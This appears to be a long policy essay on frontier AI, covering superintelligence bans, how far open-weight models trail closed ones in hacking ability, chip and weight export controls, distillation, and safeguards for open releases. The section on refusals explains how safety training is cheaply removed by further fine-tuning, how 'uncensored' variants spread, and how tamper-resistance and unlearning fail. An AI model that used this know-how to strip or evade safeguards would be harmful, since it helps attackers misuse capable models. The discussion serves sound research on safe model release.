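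A halt that applied to everyone would end the race, however many teams were competing. If only the United States halted, the current leaders would drop out and others could catch up, so the bill would make it national policy to seek international agreements and use export controls. Those agreements would need inspectors who could detect secret projects, and governments would have to trust the inspectors' findings.

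Enforcing a halt would also concentrate power. The new agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Its officials would know more than almost anyone about who had which systems, and they would influence when the pause ended and which company could resume first. Howard's fear that a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world applies to this agency too. Monitoring might begin with a few very large data centres, but if better methods let people train dangerous models on fewer chips, inspectors would have to watch many more people.

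The power to ban superintelligence is still weaker than control of it. Officials who can close a laboratory can't replace an army with superintelligence if nobody has built one. That protection disappears if the government exempts its own programs, because the ban would then stop only the state's competitors. Sanders and Casar would forbid any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence. For the ban to prevent a monopoly, that phrase would have to cover the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and someone independent of them would have to be able to check that they comply.

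## How fast frontier capability spreads and whether governments can slow it

A law that limits frontier AI to a few developers, or stops them all, keeps a dangerous ability scarce only until somebody else reproduces it. In most measurements from 2026, open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Governments can probably lengthen that lag by some months, mainly by restricting chips, but several of the controls they are considering would restrict people who have no intention of attacking anyone.

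### Measuring the lag

The most detailed public measurement concerns hacking and comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested each model on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each task. Eighteen tasks needed only a general technical background, while eight would normally need someone with more than ten years in the field.

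The testers also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

AISI concluded that open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months. In its unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

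The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got similar results by a different method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined many benchmarks into one scale by estimating each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. An extra 400 points on the scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91%. CAISI then found the American model with the same score as GLM-5.2 and checked when it came out.

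| Open model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated network | None (below Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
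| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

AISI's range of four to seven months therefore describes only the best open model. Estimates of the lag in overall ability also differ. Since January, Epoch AI's index has shown a lag of about four months, while Yusuf Mahmood told a congressional committee in April that China was generally thought to be about seven months behind.

The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run company. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or just lost track of a long plan. However, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

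The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro's runs didn't get as far. These costs are based on advertised prices, and someone who rents their own chips might pay more or less.

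### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The lag looked safer later in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, ahead of GLM-5.2, which had reached step 11, but behind the best American models, which averaged 28.5. On 41 real flaws in Chrome's engine for running web programs, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41.

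Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one run out of ten. If its true success rate were 10%, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But one success in ten runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. Against real defenders, the failed attempts might also give the attacker away.

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could build complete exploits without human help, much as Claude Mythos Preview had done about five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which benefits from alarm about open models. CAISI had separately called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, but that ranking doesn't show how it compares with Mythos Preview.

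Tests of longer attacks are less alarming. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but the leading closed models did better.

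In November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China cited the Anthropic result as evidence that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. A five-month gap is only slightly shorter than that. The larger change is in availability. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, but by September anyone could download a model with a similar ability to build exploits.

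### What the lag in months leaves out

A lag in months is the time since closed models were about as capable as today's open models. It doesn't measure how much closed models have improved since then. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model in cyber capability, but it scored 21% on the Chrome flaws, while Mythos Preview scored 57%. If closed models improve suddenly and open models are slow to follow, the measured lag may not grow until months later.

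Most comparisons also measure the lag from the date a company announces a model or puts it on sale, but the company has the model before then. Selected organisations got Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the public got Fable 5 in June. GLM-5.3's announcement in August came two months after Fable 5's release and four months after Mythos Preview's, and Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it. If open models trail public ones by four months and developers use their models internally for three months before release, the full lag is seven months.

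Those hidden months don't help most defenders, who can't prepare with a model they don't have. They matter more for the danger of a coup, because a developer's advantage over everyone else is larger than public comparisons suggest.

### Why lags differ by domain

Open models have nearly caught up in some subjects. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, against 99.5% for Mythos Preview. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. The mathematics test is now too easy to separate the models, and public problems can also end up in training data, which inflates scores. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on the private test CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

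Training priorities also affect how quickly developers catch up. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find and exploit software flaws. A computer can check whether an exploit works, which makes it easy to reward success millions of times. Developers can't check a procedure for growing a virus as easily, so cyber ability may be easier to catch up on than some kinds of biology.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as another reason. Closed models often refuse to write exploits, so a developer that trains on their answers gets many examples of ordinary programming but few of successful attacks. If so, the safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open ones, at least until a developer trains for those abilities directly.

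None of these studies measured how far open models lag in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. Governments therefore can't rely on having four to seven months before open models catch up in biology.

### How capability spreads

A developer trying to catch up can build on an existing model instead of training one from scratch. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-weight base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributed all the improvement to further training, with more reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for success) and artificial practice environments. GLM-5.2 had not achieved arbitrary code execution on the Chrome flaws, but GLM-5.3, announced two months later, could build complete exploits.

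Followers also learn from published research. Today's language models are based on a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and open-weight developers often publish descriptions of their training. Leading American companies now keep more of their methods secret, but competitors can still learn from a product that something is possible and worth trying.

Distillation is another shortcut. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* says OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have reported distillation that broke their terms of service. The House chairmen say Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to do it. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much longer the lag would be without distillation.

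Stealing a frontier model's weights can eliminate the thief's lag at once. A government that stole them would have little reason to publish them, so China's army could gain a frontier model while the lag measured on open models stayed the same. Employees who change jobs also spread knowledge, such as which experiments failed, more slowly than theft does but often legally. California, home to most of the leading American laboratories, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

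### Restricting chips

Chip controls slow a developer on any of these routes, since even a distilled model takes chips to train. The House Select Committee on China argued in April 2026 that China had excellent engineers but couldn't make enough good chips, and that the United States had failed to exploit this because of gaps in its rules and enforcement. Chinese companies had rented chips in foreign data centres, and the committee's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) describes both legal and illegal purchases.

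The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US Commerce Department rule due for publication on 19 November, covers rented computing. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will supply a significant volume of computing to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already supply computing in this way have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if they file reports.

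This binds cloud companies, chip sellers and large Chinese developers. It doesn't cover chips that China makes itself or already has, or customers who rent too little to count as significant. Computing for shopping and social-media recommendations is exempt, so inspectors will have to know what a customer uses its chips for. The department will judge applications case by case, so the effect depends on how many licences it grants.

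A rough calculation shows how much time chip controls could buy. If a developer's computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, and controls divide it by *k*, the developer reaches any given amount of computing power later by:

delay in years = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

If a developer's chip supply would otherwise quadruple each year, halving it delays the developer by six months. If the supply would only double each year, the same cut delays it by a full year. Either delay would be large compared with a lag of four to seven months. But this calculation assumes that progress depends only on computing power, and GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can gain from more training on an old base model. An essay in Lawfare goes further and calls it a fallacy that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead.

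Chip controls may also encourage Chinese companies to publish their weights. A company without enough chips to both serve its customers and train its next model can let others run the current one. In that case, the controls would delay each new Chinese model but make it more widely available.

### Stopping distillation

AI companies can close suspicious accounts, limit how much each customer uses or hide the model's reasoning, since reasoning is especially useful for training. But it is hard to tell copiers from ordinary customers. If a developer collected a million answers through 1,000 accounts over 90 days, each account would send only about 11 questions a day, fewer than many office workers send. Such a network would be easier to find if companies shared information about accounts, and the House chairmen recommend more sharing of information about threats.

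Governments can punish a developer after it copies another model's abilities. According to a commentary in Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described sanctions as "on the table". Sanctions would constrain developers that need American customers, banks or cloud services. They wouldn't reach small developers that nobody identifies, or anyone who distilled an open model whose licence allowed it. They also couldn't remove copied abilities from models already released.

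The chairmen found that American firms were supplying data used to train Chinese models. Congress could regulate those sales directly, which would be easier than catching people who use false accounts.

Some officials proposed restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that the industry's campaign against a ban went too far if it meant exempting open models from safety requirements. Retaliation would make copying less profitable, but the copied models would be just as capable.

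### Export controls on weights

The Biden administration tried to control weights directly in January 2025. Its rule required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models but exempted published weights, as the forum essay *The Open Weight Paradox* points out. The rule therefore covered models whose weights were already the hardest to get. The government never enforced it and formally withdrew it in the November chip rule.

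The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, took effect within hours because Anthropic controlled all access to the models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one candidate, since running the largest open models requires a rack of expensive ones.

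Controls on weights apply to American developers and, when the model is closed, their foreign customers, but not to foreign developers. According to an analysis in Just Security, they also do little about misuse by Americans, and applying them to open models would end open access by forcing developers to check every user's identity. Closing down American open-weight development would push the world's universities, start-ups and governments towards Chinese models, according to an August essay in Just Security.

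The First Amendment may also limit such controls in the United States, because courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections in case courts decide that they do.

Export control therefore works better for delaying access to a closed American model than for slowing the spread of open ones. The delay could still be useful if it gave defenders time, but in June the control also cut off defenders who were Anthropic's customers.

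### Bans on using Chinese models

The House chairmen's report makes twelve recommendations. Smalley lists several: an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but they do not propose stopping every American business from using them. They also want tougher action against distillation and more cooperation with allies.

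The chairmen worry most about dependence on Chinese models. Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove Chinese telecom equipment from American networks, and they expect AI to be harder to remove because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. They note that some Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A bill of materials would help buyers find Chinese models if suppliers knew what was in the products they bought from others.

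The bans would constrain federal contractors and infrastructure operators, who are easy to find and have a lot to lose, but not attackers. American purchasing rules would not have prevented the attacks the chairmen themselves cite, in which someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026, reportedly with a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model.

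If it succeeded, the proposed American initiative would reduce dependence on China but add another powerful open-weight model. A bill that Congress advanced in September would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Both plans would change who supplies open models without slowing the spread of their abilities, so the models they support need the same release tests as any other open model.

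### Whether China will restrict its own releases

Chinese developers have made most of the recent leading open models, so the Chinese government could lengthen the lag more directly than the US government can. Restricting one company would not be enough, because the lead moves between companies. CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model in November 2025, and by the following summer the lead in open-weight cyber ability had passed from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 and then to GLM-5.3.

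Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government could stop open-weight releases if it wanted to, and must have judged the risks acceptable so far. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and perhaps cloud customers, and they undercut expensive American services. They may also suit Beijing's industrial policy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a Chinese approach to general AI that prioritizes manufacturing productivity and models tailored to particular industries.

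In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but he also called for security and controllability and warned about loss of control. Some observers took his call for openness as a lasting commitment to open weights. Webster disagrees, citing Xi's remarks on security and control. Chinese policy has long demanded both development and security without saying which takes priority.

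Webster doubts that China will crack down on open models if they start to help dissidents, though many people expect it to. He argues that the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach large numbers of people, and that running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. When he wrote in mid-August, the latest government tests showed Chinese models well behind American ones at hacking. GLM-5.3 made those results less reassuring within weeks, but its weights were still released.

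The House chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. That could be a safety measure, an attempt to keep an advantage or a way to charge more. Models already published would stay in circulation, but if the restrictions held and nobody elsewhere released comparable open models, open models could quickly fall further behind the frontier. Chinese companies and the Chinese state would still have the newer models. Fewer outsiders could misuse them, but the danger Amodei fears most, an authoritarian government with powerful AI, would remain.

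## Whether open-weight models can be made safe to release

Governments would have less reason to slow the spread of open models if developers could publish weights that nobody could use for mass harm. No safeguard yet achieves this for a frontier model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little once the weights are public. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works much better, at least for specialised knowledge such as the details of a pathogen. It is less effective against skills such as hacking, which come from general ability. Decisions about release therefore still depend heavily on how much a model would add to what attackers already have.

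### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method, adapted from computer security, for estimating that addition. One of its worked examples is the use of AI to find software flaws automatically.

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In the example, the attackers range from lone hackers to state-backed groups.
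2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws, and they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. List the existing defences. Software companies run the same tools on their own code, protect it with several layers of security and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the threat worse. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had successfully automated the search with an open model.
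5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. They can use AI to find and fix flaws too.
6. State the assumptions. Here, the main one was that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

They concluded that open models added little risk in this case, but the same steps led them to the opposite conclusion for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had already caused clear harm, some ran on a phone, and good defences were hard to find.

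Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. Those six couldn't show by themselves that open models had made anyone less safe, though they weren't necessarily wrong. In biology, much of the information that worried people was already online, and two experiments had found that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in getting it.

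The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, took a similar view in 2024. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor open-weight models and to act as they improved.

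The finding about hacking is now out of date. By September 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.3, which builds complete exploits without human help, and the House chairmen could point to a reported case of criminals using an open model against banks. The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute has warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models' growing cyber abilities. The evidence in biology is less direct. Companies added biological safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, which doesn't prove that their models would have helped novices make weapons.

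According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new model with what people can already use.

Governments have followed the half of the NTIA's advice that deals with monitoring open-weight models. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch. But the British and American governments can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, so they can monitor these models much more easily than they can act on what they find.

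The test also lets small increases in danger accumulate across releases. If each new model may be 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous open model before it, fourteen successive releases at that limit will roughly double the danger. Tse and colleagues warn about this build-up and recommend reviewing the threshold periodically. A developer could also set an absolute limit that doesn't move when a competitor publishes a more dangerous model. But once attackers have an equally dangerous model, keeping to that limit would sacrifice the benefits of release while protecting hardly anybody.

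Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their test doesn't compare risks with benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of, so it can inform a decision about whether to release a model but isn't enough on its own.

### Why refusals do not survive release

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned most of what it knows. This changes the model's answers but removes little of the knowledge behind them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who describe the effect of such training as a "wrapper" on top of the model's abilities.

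Anyone who has a model's weights can undo its safety training by training it further. In one experiment cited by Toh and Jain, researchers did this to a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 worth of computing. People can also do it by accident, because even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records might make it less safe without noticing.

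Most attackers don't need to retrain a model themselves, because somebody else will publish a version without safeguards. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel found thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open models on Hugging Face. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models.

Closed models have a version of this problem. Researchers have removed a closed model's refusals through the developer's retraining service, but the developer can detect such an attempt and close the account.

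Some developers publish a screening program with their models to check requests and answers. Anyone running the model can switch the screening program off, so it won't stop a determined attacker, but it can prevent accidents and give honest companies a starting point for their own protections.

Toh and Jain conclude that testing a published model is poor evidence about its modified copies, and that nobody should publish frontier weights. Their first conclusion is right about refusals, but it would not apply to a safeguard that survived modification, which researchers have been trying to build.

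### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The most successful approach so far is to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with risky biology filtered out.

The filter had two stages. The first passed any document that contained fewer than two words from a list that included "pathogen", which cleared more than 90% of documents. In the second, a small AI model checked whether the remaining documents were actually about risky biology. Both stages together used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

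A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed the 8.4% of documents in the main round of training that the word list had flagged. In the final round, the strict filter removed 9.4% of documents and the two-stage filter removed 5.0%. The second stage therefore kept almost half of the flagged documents as harmless, which suggests that a crude filter can remove a lot of useful biology.

The researchers measured the result with questions about related but harmless biology, to avoid using real weapons knowledge. Each question had four possible answers, and always choosing the longest would have scored 46%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. After the researchers removed questions that models could answer from such clues, the filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two formats. They showed no loss in unrelated subjects.

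The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text like what they had removed. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models given safeguards after training. This is the best published evidence that a safeguard can survive release.

The experiment has clear limits, however. The retraining took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. A well-funded group could do much more. The models were also small; Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. They were deliberately weak too, since the researchers stopped once the unfiltered version could answer half of the original biology questions.

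Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers gave a filtered model the relevant scientific abstract, it answered well. Adding a second safeguard reduced this effect, but nothing they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search engine can find the information, the model would add little, because a person could look it up anyway. This is a good answer for a small model that repeats what it reads, but it is less convincing for a frontier model that can find dozens of papers, combine them and explain where an experiment went wrong.

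Researchers also tried teaching a model false biology so that it would give wrong answers rather than merely lack knowledge. This was not clearly better than filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' biology scores, perhaps because even false biology made the models more familiar with the subject.

### Tamper resistance, unlearning and removable modules

A developer that finds dangerous knowledge in its model after months of training won't want to start again with cleaner data. Several methods are meant to protect a model that already has that knowledge.

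Tamper-resistant training aims to make removing a safeguard nearly as expensive as training a new model. One approach simulates attackers' retraining during the developer's own training and favours weights that withstand it. Results so far have been poor. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing methods consistently fail within several hundred steps of retraining, and often sooner. They chose not to test one prominent method because it was expensive and delicate to run, and because earlier researchers had found that it struggled against retraining and made models less fluent.

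Researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles the internal activity that harmful examples produce in a model. On their 6.9-billion-weight models, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering until further training changed the weights. It then quickly failed, even when the new training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models' scores didn't change under the same training. Circuit breaking is still useful alongside filtering because adding it made filtered models worse at using a supplied abstract.

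Unlearning is meant to erase chosen knowledge from a finished model, which would let a developer repair a dangerous model cheaply just before release. But the usual methods hide knowledge more than they remove it, according to Tse and colleagues, and training on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back. Even true erasure would share filtering's weakness, because a capable model could use the same information if someone supplied it.

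Developers can easily overestimate both kinds of protection. A safeguard may survive the attacks its designers thought of but fail against a slightly different one. Tse and colleagues also warn that testing methods can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

Researchers at Anthropic and the software company AE Studio have studied a compromise between filtering and erasing. During training, the developer tries to confine a chosen ability to a separate module, a group of weights it can leave out of the published file. One training run could then produce both a full model for vetted scientists and a reduced one for everybody else, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each. Tse and colleagues say this has worked only at small scale. Success at a larger scale would depend on how well the ability stays inside its module, because anything the rest of the model also learns will remain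 in the published weights. A thief who got the missing module could also put it back.

Developers could instead encrypt the weights so that they run only on chips with an authorised key. Nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model. Users would also lose much of what they want from open weights, because whoever controlled the keys could refuse them access, as the provider of a closed model can.

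### Testing the worst version first

If safeguards may not survive release, a developer can test how dangerous the model is without them. OpenAI did this before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. It delayed the release and trained the model to carry out malicious tasks under controlled conditions, then compared this version with existing open and closed models. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than those models and published the weights.

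This is a better measurement than an ordinary safety test, which mostly shows how a model behaves when no one has altered it. Özcan and colleagues note that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have since appeared. OpenAI had assumed that people would make them, so their appearance doesn't undermine the decision to release gpt-oss.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI compared its model with a "moving target", used its own internal standards and had no outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. If those models were as capable as they seemed, they became part of the baseline for the next company's release decision.

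A worst-case test reveals only the abilities that testers manage to draw out. Testers who had retrained GLM-5.2 for a few days, for example, would probably have missed most of the hacking ability that Z.ai later drew out of the same base model. Test results are therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how much computing power and expert time went into the test.

Few groups could repeat Z.ai's training, which provides some protection. But the developer of a widely used model has to consider what the best-equipped group might do and then share.

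### The hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most informative recent case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI announced on 23 October 2026 and planned to release with open weights by 4 November. To limit misuse, Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. It also reported how the model would have performed without the cuts, which developers rarely do.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training. The model got better at exploiting software flaws as that training increased. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

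The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to gain the ability to run arbitrary code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
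|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the extra training raised the score by 57 points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement and was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

The difference may matter even less to an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent chance of success, allowing six attempts instead of three would raise the two versions' scores to about 96% and 99%. Real attempts at the same task often fail for the same reason, so the gap would probably close more slowly.

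The cuts achieved more by the marginal-risk test. The full version would have scored almost five points above DeepSeek's open model, and the released version scored almost five points below it. This matches Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026). Moonshot also says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

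But the most capable closed models keep improving, so this rule would allow Moonshot to publish a more dangerous model every few months. The rule protects people only if defenders can use those months to prepare.

All the scores come from Moonshot, and its test may be easier than others. Kimi K3 was able to run any code on a third of Moonshot's tasks, but never did so on the 41 Chrome flaws in the British and American assessment. Its overall score in that assessment was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is more reliable than the scores, because both versions were tested on the same tasks.

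Moonshot may also have had a legal motive. A week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether the draft would apply to a general model with those capabilities, but a company planning to publish one had good reason to look careful.

### Why biology may be different

K3.1 Pro may have kept so much of its hacking ability because Moonshot missed some of the security material, or because most of that ability comes from general programming skill. Moonshot's test can't separate these explanations, but the second is probably at least partly right. To exploit a flaw, a model has to understand how a large program works, write code and correct its own mistakes. Customers want these same skills, so a developer can't remove them without ruining the product.

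Hacking skill is also easy to rebuild because computers can check exploits automatically. A team with enough chips could have the model practise until the ability returned, without needing much text about attacks. Moonshot left out security tasks late in the process, during the extra training that turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3's weights were already public, so anyone able to repeat that training could include those tasks.

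Dangerous biology depends more on particular facts discovered in a laboratory, such as how a certain mutation affects a virus. A model can't easily deduce these facts from general scientific knowledge, and it can't practise growing viruses inside a computer. They also appear in a fairly narrow set of documents, so they are easier to find and remove. Filtering those documents out of the training data might therefore remove knowledge that the model couldn't readily replace.

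Both experiments' results fit this explanation but don't prove it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training and tested whether small models knew facts. Moonshot filtered late and tested whether a huge model could complete tasks. The timing alone might explain much of the difference in results.

Some of the danger in biology also comes from a model's general skill. A model that has never read about a pathogen might still help someone plan experiments, interpret failed ones or make sense of papers they found. If lack of such help is the main obstacle for novices, filtering facts out of training data will protect people less than the *Deep Ignorance* results suggest.

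A developer could learn more by running Moonshot's comparison for biology, with and without filtering, on a model near the frontier. This would be expensive because a fair test of filtering from the start would mean training a frontier model twice, while Moonshot only had to vary the later stages of training. A removable module might lower the cost by producing both versions in one training run, if researchers can make the method work on models that large.

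## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

If developers can't reliably remove dangerous abilities from the models they publish, attackers and defenders will use the same abilities. The industry's open-weights letter predicts that defenders will gain more from this, while Amodei thinks attackers may.

People disagree about whether giving everyone a better model would raise or lower the expected harm from attacks. Those who expect harm to fall point out that defenders far outnumber attackers, can examine their own systems first and can share every fix. Those who expect it to rise reply that defenders have to close every gap because an attacker needs only one. Both descriptions fit most computer networks, so much of the effect depends on how many gaps defenders close.

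### How the balance can tip

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the same improvement can help attackers at first and defenders later. In their model of software, a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds *D* of them, also at random, and fixes them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. On average, that leaves:

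usable flaws = *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

Suppose a program has ten flaws and both sides have equally good tools. If each side finds two, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker will have an average of 1.6 flaws that the defender missed. If each finds five, that average rises to 2.5. But if each finds nine, the defender has missed only one, and the average falls to 0.9. Better tools therefore help the attacker until each side can find half the flaws, and help the defender after that.

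Garfinkel and Dafoe add that the defender does better if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, because a defender who scans first can then remove the flaws the attacker would have found. But their simple model assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The result depends heavily on the second assumption. The table shows the flaws left for the attacker to use when the defender fixes only some of them in time.

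| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Defender fixes all it finds | Fixes half | Fixes a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

If defenders fix no more than half of the vulnerabilities they find, they never gain an advantage over attackers, however good the tools become. Whether wide access to AI makes software safer therefore depends at least as much on how many vulnerabilities defenders fix as on how capable the models are.

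### Finding, fixing and installing

Project Glasswing is the largest public test so far of whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to let selected organisations search their software for vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar.

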